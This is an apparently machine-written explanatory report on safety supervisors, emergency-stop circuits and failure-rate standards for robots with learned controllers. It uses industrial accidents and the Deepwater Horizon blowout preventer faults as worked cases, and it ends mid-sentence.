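# Safety supervisors and emergency halts for robots and other machines controlled by AI

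## What a safety supervisor does and what counts as a safe stop

A safety supervisor is a component that monitors a machine and can stop it regardless of what the main controller commands. The main controller is the software that runs the machine's ordinary work. It may be a fixed program on a factory arm or a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on examples. The idea of a separate supervisor is much older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from factory machinery. Learned policies have made supervisors more important because nobody can predict everything a large neural network will do in a new situation.

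Suppose a learned policy controls a robot arm on a wheeled base that carries parts across a workshop, and a person comes round a shelf and walks towards it. The technical manual *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, describes how the base of such a machine can drive into a worker and how the arm can crush a limb against other equipment.

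A policy may not respond immediately to a person in the camera's view. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the timing of π0, a policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It predicts 50 movements at a time and carries out 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot's control rate, before planning again. This takes 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively, during which new camera images don't change the plan unless something interrupts the sequence. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety standards assume, covers roughly a metre in that time.

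### From sensor to motor

The supervisor interrupts the robot. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study by Siemens engineers, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) divide this work into detection, evaluation and reaction. On the workshop robot, a laser scanner low on the base could handle detection by measuring the distance to whatever is nearby. A small dedicated computer would then handle evaluation by comparing that distance with a limit. Reaction consists of the halt channel, which is the whole path by which the stop command reaches the motors, and the braking itself.

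Supervisors monitor the machine as well as people, because either can cause trouble. A watchdog timer triggers a halt or a reset when the main controller's periodic "still running" signal, called the heartbeat, fails to arrive in time. An anomaly detector reacts to readings that depart from the normal pattern, such as odd motor currents, tracking errors and dropped camera frames, which a different survey, also called *Physical AI* (2026), lists among the signs of a failing robot.

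A supervisor's evaluation can have more than two outcomes. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for people and robots who share an assembly task. It can let the robot continue, reduce its speed, order a protective stop or order an emergency stop. If the person is at a safe distance but the arm is moving too fast, the arm slows down. If the person is too close, or the contact force is too high, the monitor orders a protective stop, which is automatic. An emergency signal overrides everything else. The monitor's designers used Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that each of seven test situations leads to the intended response. The proofs cover the decision rule but not the accuracy of the sensor data, so if the scanner reports a clear floor while someone is standing there, the robot will continue, as the rule specifies.

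Evaluation also has to cover what happens after the stop. Supervisors normally latch, meaning they hold the stopped state until a person deliberately resets it. In the Siemens test cell, the operator has to clear the protected opening and acknowledge the stop on a screen. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, add that resetting an emergency-stop button must not itself restart the machine. They also say the button should supplement automatic protection and never replace it, because the button does nothing until somebody notices the danger and reaches it.

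### Why the supervisor is separate, and how separation fails

Developers should train the policy to stop for people, but the supervisor also has to guard against the policy's own faults, and a safeguard that the policy can overrule gives little protection against them. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore calls for force and collision protection that the task model cannot directly override. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) includes independent safety mechanisms, such as a dedicated supervisor, among its criteria for judging whether a learned model is ready for industry.

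A further reason is that a computer busy with other work may pass on a stop request late. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis for a medical robot, traces slow stops to delays in speech processing, a stalled user interface and an overloaded system. It proposes sending stop requests over a high-priority, safety-rated channel with a guaranteed response time.

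A supervisor in its own enclosure may still not be independent, because it can share almost anything else with the system it supervises. When one event disables several channels that were supposed to fail separately, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

A safety supervisor may share a sensor with the policy it monitors. Gao and colleagues point out that if both rely on the same estimate of the robot's position and that estimate is out of date, both will be wrong at the same time. Adding a second sensor helps less if it shares a clock, a calibration procedure or training data with the first.

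In the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop command runs on the same ordinary onboard computer as the policy that keeps the robot balanced, so Ding and colleagues claim no safety rating for that part of the stop chain. They also gave the robot an obstacle stop based on its own lidar (a laser distance sensor), but left it out of their safety argument because they had not established its independence.

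Many motor drives feed their control electronics from a separate 24-volt supply, but Werner and colleagues note that this supply fails when the mains does unless the installation has an uninterruptible power supply. Without one, a mains failure leaves the drive unable to brake the motor or hold up a load.

When the same team designs the policy and the safety supervisor, it can build the same mistaken assumption into both, and this kind of shared flaw is the hardest to find. For example, a team that assumes people walk upright may build that assumption into the policy's training data and into the height of the scanner beam. Both then fail when a person crawls under a bench to fetch a dropped screw. Safety-rated motor drives often use two position sensors and two processors that compare their data, and each processor has its own means of shutting off the motor. This duplication protects well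 against a broken part, but much less against a mistaken assumption built into both halves.

### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, and Werner and colleagues give examples of machines for them.

A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. For example, if someone opens the guard on a machine that can coast safely, the motor loses power and slows to a halt without braking.

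A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A sugar centrifuge with an unbalanced load needs this kind of stop because its drum weighs tons and could break loose. The drive has to brake the drum as quickly as possible, since coasting would take far too long.

A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. For example, a machine tool operator may need to measure a workpiece halfway through a job. Without power the tool would lose its exact position, so the motor holds it in place while a monitor checks that it does not move.

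Categories 1 and 2 both depend on category 0, which cuts the drive power immediately, as a fallback. Controlled braking needs a working drive, and a defective one may speed the motor up when it should be slowing it down. For the centrifuge, Werner and colleagues consider it essential to monitor the deceleration, so that the safety function cuts the power if the speed does not fall as planned. The power is also cut if the machine moves unexpectedly during a category 2 stop. An emergency-stop button is allowed to trigger only a category 0 or category 1 stop, both of which end with the drive power off.

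The type of stop affects the path a robot arm takes as it brakes. According to the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes such arms, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path until it is still. An arm that leaves its path can endanger someone standing beside it by passing through space that looked free.

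### States that last without power

The supervisor brings the machine to a safe state, meaning one in which the hazard is acceptably low. For most factory machines that means standing still with the power off, and much of the engineering above is based on that assumption.

A part is fail-safe if its own failure leaves the system in a safe state. In an old railway semaphore, a broken control cable lets the signal arm drop to "stop". Many machine brakes work the same way. Springs press the brake shut and electricity holds it open, so a cut wire stops the machine.

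A machine is fail-passive if it stays in its safe state without power or computation. The workshop robot's base is fail-passive when parked on a level floor. A motor holding a load in the air is not, because the load falls when the current stops. OSHA's manual describes a hydraulic equivalent, in which a line bursts and the arm drops on a worker. A spring-operated brake on the vertical axis can make such a machine fail-passive.

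Some machines have only an active safe state, which lasts as long as a controller keeps working. For example, Ding and colleagues point out that a two-legged robot falls if it loses power in mid-step. Its safe state is to stand still and balance, which requires working sensors, software, motors and battery. The supervisor then has to rely on the controller it was supposed to be independent of. Milder versions of this problem are common. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no response is safe in every situation, and mentions robots that carry a person or hold something hot or fragile. Our workshop robot has the same problem when it lifts a heavy part above somebody's feet, because only motor power keeps its gripper closed.

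### Missed detections and false halts

A supervisor can be wrong in two ways. In a missed detection, it fails to recognise a real hazard in time. In a false halt, which industry calls a nuisance trip, it stops the machine when there is no hazard.

Most adjustments that reduce one kind of error increase the other. Suppose the workshop robot stops for anything within two metres. Raising the limit to three metres would make it stop earlier for an approaching person, but it would also stop for everyone who walks past at two and a half metres. Or suppose reflections from a metal shelf keep triggering the scanner. Requiring three scans in a row to agree would remove most of these false halts, but the robot would react two scans later to a real person.

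The mammography analysis contains the same conflict, in separate entries. It recommends confidence filtering for spoken commands and a guarded or press-and-hold button to prevent unintended stops, and it warns that slow polling and aggressive filtering can delay fault detection. Each measure is sensible, but a button that is harder to press by accident also takes longer to press in an emergency. The analysis grades the late stop "High" and the needless one "Low", which seems right for a robot next to a patient. The grading would be less obvious for a machine that becomes dangerous when it stops, or one that halts so often that its operators are tempted to disable the scanner.

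A second sensor does not remove the conflict between misses and false halts either. For example, two scanners might each miss 1% of people and report a person in 1% of empty scenes. If either scanner can stop the robot, both miss only one person in 10,000, but the rate of false halts nearly doubles. If both have to agree, false halts fall to one in 10,000 empty scenes, but misses nearly double. These figures assume that the scanners err independently, which is not true when both face the same low sun. To reduce both errors together, the designer needs better information, or a milder first response, such as slowing down, that makes a false alarm less disruptive.

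### Time as a budget

The system must detect and evaluate a hazard, transmit the stop command and bring the machine to a halt before the hazard causes harm. Ding and colleagues drew up a time budget for these steps in their test cell, where a walking humanoid robot stops when someone crosses a light curtain, a row of light beams across the cell's open side.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain registers the person | 11 ms |
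| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety computer completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link carries the stop command | 30–39 ms; limit 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The estimated worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, during which a walking person covers nearly 1.8 metres. That total matches a radio link delay of 39 milliseconds. If the link took the full 192 milliseconds that its watchdog permits, the total would be close to 1.3 seconds and the distance about two metres, in a workspace of only 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, in which case their speeds add up.

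The mechanical stop takes nearly all of the time. A faster computer would save some hundredths of a second, while a lower walking speed or a better way of stopping could save much more. The supervisor therefore has to act on where the robot would come to rest, not just on whether it is still inside its permitted area. Gao and colleagues observe that a robot within its position limit may already be moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

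Everything so far assumes that the supervisor works. Engineers measure how often it fails using PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect people when needed. IFA (2017), the same German institute, explains that PFH suits functions in frequent or continuous use. For a function that a plant needs once a year or less, engineers use the probability that it fails when called on. Because PFH is calculated from the failure rates of parts, it doesn't count false halts or cases where a working detector mistakes a crouching person for a box.

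Each of the following cases examines one part of a safety system closely. The emergency stop of an industrial robot cell shows how engineers calculate PFH and the distance a light curtain must stand from the robot. The Deepwater Horizon case covers a last-resort device whose faults stayed hidden until the crew needed it. Mars Pathfinder's resets in 1997 illustrate watchdog timers and how a halt signal can take priority over other work. The inspection robot and fighter jet cases cover supervisors that take control from the main controller. The Uber test-car crash of 2018 shows the danger of waiting to rule out a false alarm, and experiments with learned failure detectors show how well software can recognise failures that nobody specified in advance. In the Cruise dragging of 2023 and the Waymo stoppage of 2025, stopping was not enough. The report then returns to the humanoid, the hardest case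 for a safe state, before covering what laws and standards require and comparing the cases.

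## The emergency stop of an industrial robot cell

On 25 January 1979 a storage machine at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed a 25-year-old worker, Robert Williams. The machine was five storeys high and used one-ton carts with mechanical arms to store and retrieve castings. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983) reports testimony that it had apparently been miscounting the parts in stock, so Williams climbed into the racks to get parts by hand. The carts were still running, and an arm on one of them hit him in the head. A jury awarded his family $10 million against the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, which said its equipment was not at fault. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

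A modern robot cell normally has a fence, a gate switch or light curtain at the opening, and red emergency-stop buttons within reach. The buttons and the switch or light curtain usually share one stop circuit, and engineers now judge other ways of stopping a machine against its design.

### From the button to the motors

The button has a mushroom-shaped head that stays down after a press until someone twists it. The head sits above two normally closed contacts, which are switches that each carry a small current while the button is up. Pressing the head forces both contacts open and stops the current.

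The robot stops when the emergency-stop circuit loses current, so a broken wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply stops it just as pressing the button does. If pressing the button instead switched a current on, a broken wire could go unnoticed until somebody pressed the button and the robot didn't stop.

A short circuit is more dangerous than a break. If a heavy cart crushes the cable and two conductors touch, current can bypass the contact and keep flowing while the button is down. The button therefore has two contacts, each on its own loop of wire. Both loops end at a safety relay, a small device dedicated to one stop function, or at a safety controller, which is programmable and can handle many. If only one loop opens, either device stops the robot and blocks a restart until someone has dealt with the fault. Many designs also send short test pulses down the two loops at different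 moments, so that a short between them makes a pulse appear on the wrong loop. The pulses do not reveal a contact that has stuck closed, because they pass through it as they would through a healthy one. That fault shows up only at the next press, when only the other loop opens.

On the output side, the safety controller holds two contactors closed. A contactor is a heavy switch with a coil that pulls it shut and a spring that opens it. The two are wired in series in the power line to the robot's motor drives, so either can cut the power alone. The controller performs a category 0 stop by removing the coil current. Both contactors then spring open, the drives lose power and the spring-operated brakes on the joints close.

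Electric arcs can weld a contactor's contacts together, and a welded contactor stays closed even when its coil is switched off. To detect this, each contactor has an auxiliary contact rigidly linked to the main contacts, so it cannot close while a main contact is welded. The safety controller checks the auxiliary contacts before it permits a restart. If one contactor welds, the other still stops the robot, and the robot won't start again until someone replaces the welded contactor.

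The emergency stop signal does not pass through the main controller. It cuts power to the drives, so they cannot carry out movement commands even if a learned policy keeps sending them after someone presses the button. The signal therefore doesn't need priority over those commands in a queue.

Many newer drives replace the contactors with a function called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second in a precise sequence. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the drive cannot produce torque even though it remains connected to the mains. This avoids contactor wear and allows a quicker restart. But the motor's terminals may still be live, so an electrician cannot rely on safe torque off for protection from shock, and an arm without torque will sink unless a brake holds it.

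Some robots use controlled braking before their drives lose power. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, for a modular robot arm, describes a category 1 emergency stop, in which the arm brakes and the drives lose power after 300 milliseconds. If the safety system detects an internal error, it cuts the power immediately, because controlled braking might fail. The fixed delay limits how long a defective drive can keep moving the arm after someone presses the emergency stop.

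### Reset, and why the button is only a supplement

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) govern how the stop behaves. ISO 13850 covers the emergency-stop function, and ISO 13849-1 covers the control circuits that carry out safety functions in general. Wen and Tan (2026) summarise the rules in ISO 13849-1 in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. A safety stop takes priority over start commands and ordinary stops, and it stays in force until conditions are safe for a restart. If the design includes a manual reset, it may only prepare the machine to accept a separate start command.

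Restarting after an emergency stop takes three deliberate actions: releasing the button, pressing reset and then giving the start command. The steps are separate because the person who releases the button may not be able to see whether a colleague is still behind the robot. On the RobCo arm, a flashing reset button means that all the safety conditions are met, and a steady light means that the robot is active again. According to the sensor manufacturer Leuze, the emergency stop button must stop the entire machine unless doing so would create another hazard.

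The position of the reset button matters for the same reason. A person who can reach it from inside the cell can re-enable the robot while standing next to it. Until recently, the relevant standard required only that the reset be out of reach from the danger zone. Markus Erdorf of Leuze explains in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025) that designers now have to calculate the distance.

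RobCo offers one input that resets itself, so the arm starts moving again as soon as the sensor is clear. The company restricts it to suitable devices such as lidar scanners. A scanner can detect a person for as long as they stand on the floor it covers, but a light curtain across a doorway clears once the person has walked through, so the robot could restart with them inside.

As Ding and colleagues note, ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complement to other protection. Williams's death illustrates why. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that half an hour passed before anyone found Williams's body. A working button at the foot of the racks would have made no difference, because nobody knew to press it. Posch also describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker crushed by a robot arm at a Japanese plant in 1981. His colleagues were present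 but did not know how to switch the robot off, which they could have done by opening the safety fence.

A light curtain does not depend on anyone's attention or training, and it responds far faster than a bystander could understand what was happening and reach a button. The button is still useful for hazards that no sensor covers, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

### Grading the circuit

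ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a to PL e by its rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). PL d covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶, and PL e covers anything lower. At 10⁻⁷, a function in continuous use would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years.

The performance level (PL) a machine needs depends on how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A large robot arm that operators approach many times a shift needs PL d if they have a realistic chance of avoiding it, and PL e if they do not.

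Engineers estimate the PL of a circuit starting from its architecture, which the standard sorts into categories. In category B, a single fault can disable the stop. The same is true in category 1, but well-tried components make the fault less likely. Category 2 adds periodic tests, but a fault can still disable the stop between tests. In category 3, no single fault disables the stop, which in practice requires two channels. Some faults remain undetected, however, and a combination of them can disable it. Category 4 also has two channels, with diagnostics good enough to find faults before they accumulate. The RobCo arm's emergency stop is category 3 and PL d. The circuit with two monitored contactors described above can reach category 4 and PL e.

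The next factor is the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, or MTTFD. For parts that wear out with use, it depends on how often they operate. In a worked example, the switch manufacturer IDEC assumes that 10% of emergency-stop switches will have failed dangerously by 100,000 operations. The standard divides that number by one tenth of the yearly operations. A button pressed once on each of 250 working days therefore has an MTTFD of 4,000 years, while one pressed 100 times a day has an MTTFD of 40 years. The 4,000-year figure means that among 4,000 such switches in normal service, about one a year would fail dangerously, not that a single switch would last that long.

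Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs. A welded contactor counts as detected only if the controller reads its auxiliary contact. The standard calls coverage medium from 90% and high from 99%. Hidden faults are less of a problem here than in a device that sits unused for years, such as the one on the Deepwater Horizon, because every restart tests the contactors again.

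Ding and colleagues report results for a complete emergency-stop circuit from a Siemens application example. The circuit has a two-contact button, a safety controller with input and output modules, and two monitored contactors. The table gives the circuit's dangerous failures per hour under ISO 13849-1 and under IEC 62061, a parallel standard for the same kind of circuit.

| Part of the circuit | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
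|---|---|---|
| Detection: button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: input module, controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The failure rates of the three parts add up, because the stop fails if any one of them fails. A year has 8,760 hours, so the ISO total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour comes to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years. A company with 10,000 such cells should expect about two dangerous failures every three years. Most of these would probably hurt nobody, since an accident also requires that someone need the stop while it isn't working.

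Electronics contribute two-thirds of the ISO total. The controller and the output module account for 2 × 10⁻⁹ each, and the input module for 1 × 10⁻⁹. Ding and colleagues built the humanoid cell with the same kind of detection and evaluation but without contactors, so they could not calculate a total for it.

### Why the second channel helps less than it seems

The contactor figures in the two columns differ by a factor of five, although the hardware is identical. The explanation lies in common-cause failure.

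If a contactor fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a stop circuit with only one contactor fails at the same rate. With a second contactor in the line and both tested once a year, the stop is lost only if both fail between tests. Either can fail first, so the rate of first failures is 2λ. The other then works alone for half a year on average. If the two fail independently, the chance that it fails in that time is λ × T/2, where T is the 8,760 hours between tests. Multiplying the two gives λ² × T, or about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. By this estimate, the second contactor cuts the circuit's dangerous failure rate by a factor of more than a thousand.

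In reality the contactors share a cabinet, a supply voltage and often a production batch. Heat, vibration or a surge can weld both at once. Engineers represent this by a beta factor, β, the share of dangerous failures that hit both channels together. The failure rate of the pair is then approximately

(1 − β)² × λ² × T + β × λ

With β at 10%, the independent part is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ and the common-cause part is 10⁻⁸, about 140 times larger. The second contactor therefore improves the circuit tenfold, instead of the roughly thousandfold improvement it would give if all failures were independent. Testing every day instead of every year would reduce the total by less than 1%, while halving β would cut it almost in half. A third contactor of the same type in the same cabinet would help very little.

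The Siemens calculation under IEC 62061 uses a common-cause share (β) of 10%, while the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 is based on 2%. This fivefold difference almost exactly matches the gap between the two contactor figures, so nearly all of the remaining risk in the pair comes from the assumed share, which nobody measured on these contactors. The button's figure differs in the opposite direction, probably because ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD that a designer may claim, and a rarely used button exceeds the cap. The figure of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ therefore indicates that the circuit is comfortably within PL e, but it is not a forecast accurate to three digits.

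Under ISO 13849-1, most designers score their design against a checklist instead of estimating β. They award points for measures such as separate cable routes and different technologies in the two channels, and the design needs at least 65 points to pass. The checklist is quick to use, but the result depends on how honestly the designer fills it in.

### A two-channel stop on one chip

Wen and Tan's prototype combines these elements, with software replacing most of the relays. They developed it with the Volvo Group for self-driving vehicles at closed sites such as ports and mines. The industry is moving safety functions onto the powerful chips that run other vehicle software, which makes it harder to show that the safety functions are independent of that software. ISO 13849-1 requires evidence that other software on shared hardware cannot block or delay the safety response.

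The chip contains a standard processor core and an area of programmable logic configured as a second processor of a different design. Each processor reads its own contacts on the emergency-stop button and works out separately whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds it sends the other a short message with its state, a sequence number and a checksum. If the two disagree for 30 milliseconds, the processor that detects the mismatch enters an error state and stays there until someone resets it. The delay prevents false halts when the processors read the contacts at slightly different moments. It doesn't slow the response to an actual press, because each processor acts on the press without waiting for the other.

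Each processor also keeps two copies of its safety data and compares them every millisecond, checks its program for corruption, and tests its registers and timers. A watchdog timer restarts the processor if the main program hangs for 50 milliseconds.

The prototype reached diagnostic coverage of 96% on the standard core and 93% on the configured processor. Wen and Tan calculated these percentages by averaging the typical values the standard lists for each diagnostic method, rather than by measuring coverage. On the configured processor, the values were 60% for the self-test and 90% for each of the two memory checks, which average 80% for the logic. Inputs and outputs were each assigned 99% because the two processors compare them, which brought the overall average to 93%.

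The 99% for the outputs is generous, because the prototype only switches indicator lamps and has no circuit that would stop a vehicle. Nothing reads the outputs back either, so a failed output driver would go undetected, as Wen and Tan acknowledge. If an assessor gave the outputs no credit, both averages would fall to between 59% and 63%, far below the 90% that the design needs.

The common-cause score has a similar weakness. It is 80 points, above the minimum of 65, but 25 of those points are for resistance to electromagnetic interference and similar disturbances, which Wen and Tan did not test but expect a finished vehicle to have. Without those points the score is 55, below the minimum. The two processors also share a chip, and a disturbance to a common power supply could affect both in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. Wen and Tan claim PL d for the design, which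 seems a reasonable target for a finished product, but the prototype alone does not support the claim.

Testers deliberately introduced faults to check how the prototype reacts. They disconnected each of one processor's two button inputs in turn, then used software commands to make that processor report itself as faulty. In all four cases, the other processor detected the mismatch and entered the error state. Swapping the processors' roles gave equivalent results. The system also detected the discrepancy when testers altered a computed memory checksum.

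Pulling out a wire created a real fault, and the prototype handled it correctly. But most of the software commands set the fault flag directly, so they show that the system stops once it has registered a fault, not that its self-tests would detect a damaged register or memory cell. Wen and Tan list tests with physical faults, power disturbances and temperature changes as future work.

### How far away the light curtain must stand

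A reliable circuit is of little use if the person reaches the robot before it stops. The standard for this is ISO 13855, and its current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The formula that most engineers learned comes from the previous edition:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance between the light curtain and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when a beam is blocked until the robot is no longer dangerous. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before it blocks a beam.

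For example, a fixed robot might have a light curtain that can detect objects 30 millimetres across. The curtain and safety circuit respond in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, so the total stopping time T is 0.5 seconds. The added distance C for this curtain is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. At the standard hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second, the minimum distance S would be 1,000 + 128 = 1,128 millimetres. Because this exceeds 500 millimetres, the standard allows the designer to use the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second instead, since a person that far away has to walk before they can reach the arm. S is then 800 + 128 = 928 millimetres. The designer measures S from the nearest point that the arm and its tool can reach, not from the robot's base.

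The 2024 edition changes the last term. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the new version:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C. The designer now has to consider whether someone could reach over, through or under the curtain, and use the largest allowance. Z covers factors such as measurement error and brake wear. If reaching through the beams still gives 128 millimetres and the designer adds 50 for the brakes, the curtain in the example moves back to 978 millimetres. A low curtain that people can lean over may need to be much further away. Erdorf puts the maximum allowance for reaching over at 1,200 millimetres, which would bring the total to 2,050. In that case a taller curtain may well be cheaper than the extra floor space.

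The revision also changes the rules for barriers made of a few widely spaced beams. Erdorf says the lowest beam may now be at most 200 millimetres above the floor, down from 300, to stop people crawling underneath. Beams may be at most 400 millimetres apart, which rules out the two-beam barriers that some factories used.

Because T is multiplied by walking speed, every extra tenth of a second adds 160 millimetres to the required distance. Pilz notes that a designer who measures T must use the highest of ten results. For a robot with a learned policy, the designer should measure T at the highest speed and load that the safety system permits, since the policy may choose a movement that nobody saw during testing.

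The standard explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling. A person running at 4 metres per second would cover the 928 millimetres in less than a quarter of a second, while the arm was still moving. The standard also covers only people aged 14 and over, and does not protect against objects the machine throws. These limits are acceptable in a factory with trained staff, but a robot in a shop or a home would need different assumptions.

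### What the failure rate leaves out

PFH describes random hardware failures, such as a contact that welds shut or a chip that burns out. ISO 13849-1 distinguishes these from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design or procedures. A systematic failure happens every time its triggering conditions occur, so a failure rate per hour does not describe it well. The PFH total excludes systematic failures, and the standard requires careful design, documentation and testing to address them.

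An engineer might measure the stopping time with an empty gripper, although the robot will carry heavy castings in production. The loaded arm takes longer to stop, so a light curtain positioned using that measurement is too close to the robot. The arm can then hit someone even if every component works and the circuit keeps its PL e rating.

The calculation also omits software design errors. The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the Siemens controller does not include the chance that the engineer who programmed the cell connected the gate switch to the wrong robot.

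The calculation also assumes that the sensor can detect the hazard. Unhooking the fence around Urada's robot cut the power, but Urada climbed over it. Posch describes a similar accident in the United States in 1984, when an operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, bypassing the interlocked gate, and the back end of the robot crushed him. A gate switch detects only an open gate, so even one with a PFH of zero would not have stopped either robot.

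## Deepwater Horizon: a last-resort shutdown with hidden faults

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of large hydraulic valves for closing it off. An automatic shutdown was meant to close the valves if an accident cut the preventer off from the rig, but the well stayed open and a major oil spill followed.

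Investigators later found faults in both of the control units that could trigger the shutdown. These were dormant failures, which stay hidden until someone needs the device. Unlike a robot cell's contactors, the blowout preventer's automatic shutdown could go unused on the seabed for months.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, treats the blowout preventer as a safety instrumented system in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The oil and chemical industries use this term for sensors, a logic unit and final elements, such as valves, that together bring a plant to a safe state.

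### How the deadman function worked

The blowout preventer could close the well in several ways. An annular preventer squeezes a rubber ring around the drill pipe, and a pipe ram closes around the pipe from two sides. The last resort was the blind shear ram, whose blades cut through the pipe and then seal the whole opening.

The automatic shutdown, called the deadman function, closed the blind shear ram. Either of the blowout preventer's two control pods, blue or yellow, could carry it out. Each pod had two computers, A and B, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to do it alone.

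Once the crew had armed the function from the rig, the computers monitored three conditions: loss of electrical power and communication from the rig, loss of communication with the other pod, and loss of hydraulic pressure from the rig. The shutdown started only if all three occurred together, so a single broken cable could not trigger it and cut the drill pipe during normal work. The explosion probably caused all three.

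Each computer then had to restart on its own 9-volt battery and open a series of valves, using current from a 27-volt battery shared by both computers in its pod. One valve released high-pressure fluid from storage bottles on the seabed, and the fluid drove the blind shear ram shut. The programmed sequence lasted 37 seconds.

### The faults in the two pods

The blue pod had missing, broken or wrongly connected wires. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical analysis for the Chemical Safety Board, proposes that these faults made computer A behave as if the rig's power and communication had failed, so it connected the 27-volt battery to the pressure sensors to watch for the loss of hydraulic pressure. Engineering Services did not have full access to the design and calls this a hypothesis. Over the 71 days between the blowout preventer's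 deployment and the accident, the sensors could have used as much as 80% of the battery's capacity. The battery was also past its recommended life. When it ran down, neither computer in the pod could open the valves.

The yellow pod had a fault in the valve that controlled the blind shear ram. The valve contained two coils of wire, one for each computer. Current in either coil would create a magnetic field that pulled up an iron plunger and opened the valve. One coil was wired backwards, so when both computers switched on their coils, the two fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut.

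The yellow pod probably worked on the night of the accident because it had a second fault, a defective 9-volt battery in computer B. Only computer A could energise its coil, and the valve opened. If someone had replaced the battery beforehand, the yellow pod would probably have failed as well.

This explanation also accounts for test results that at first seemed contradictory. When technicians raised the yellow pod in May 2010, the valve did not open. In onshore tests the following year, with the original valve back in place, the pod completed the shutdown all three times, though slowly the first time. Part of the confusion arose because testers believed that one device powered a single coil and another powered both, when the reverse was true. Engineering Services conclude that computer B's battery died during the first onshore shutdown test, after which coil A worked unopposed.

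The battery would have had less capacity in the near-freezing water on the seabed, so the investigators infer that it was already too weak on 20 April. They also considered an explanation they thought less likely, that both computers were working but slightly out of step. In laboratory tests, a delay of more than 250 milliseconds between the coils let a wrongly wired valve open in short pulses. Such pulses might have moved the ram part of the way.

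Transocean, which operated the rig, said that the blue pod carried out the shutdown and that its battery ran down afterwards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board rejects this, partly because of the wiring faults that later tests revealed.

### Why the blind shear ram did not seal the well

The crew first tried to close an annular preventer at about 9:43 p.m., but it leaked. About four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the space around the drill pipe and stopped the flow. The first explosions followed at about 9:49.

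According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, closing the pipe ram probably bent the drill pipe. Pressure from the well stayed high inside the pipe, but the pressure outside it, above the closed ram, was much lower. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the wall on the outside of a slight curve has a larger area than the wall on the inside. The high internal pressure therefore pushed harder towards the outside of the curve and buckled the pipe, a mechanism engineers call effective compression.

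The bend pushed part of the pipe beyond the edges of the shear blades. When the blind shear ram closed, it cut only some of the pipe and crushed the rest between surfaces without blades. The ram could not close fully, and the cut opened a new path for the oil.

Other investigations reached different conclusions about the timing and cause. They estimated that the blind shear ram activated days after the accident, according to Offshore's *Buckled pipe at core of Macondo event says US Chemical Safety Board* (2014). It could have activated on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a separate mechanism that also closes the ram. Fort Worth Business' *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* says most other investigators believed that the pipe buckled days into the spill, either because forces at its ends compressed it or because the rush of oil and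 gas bent it.

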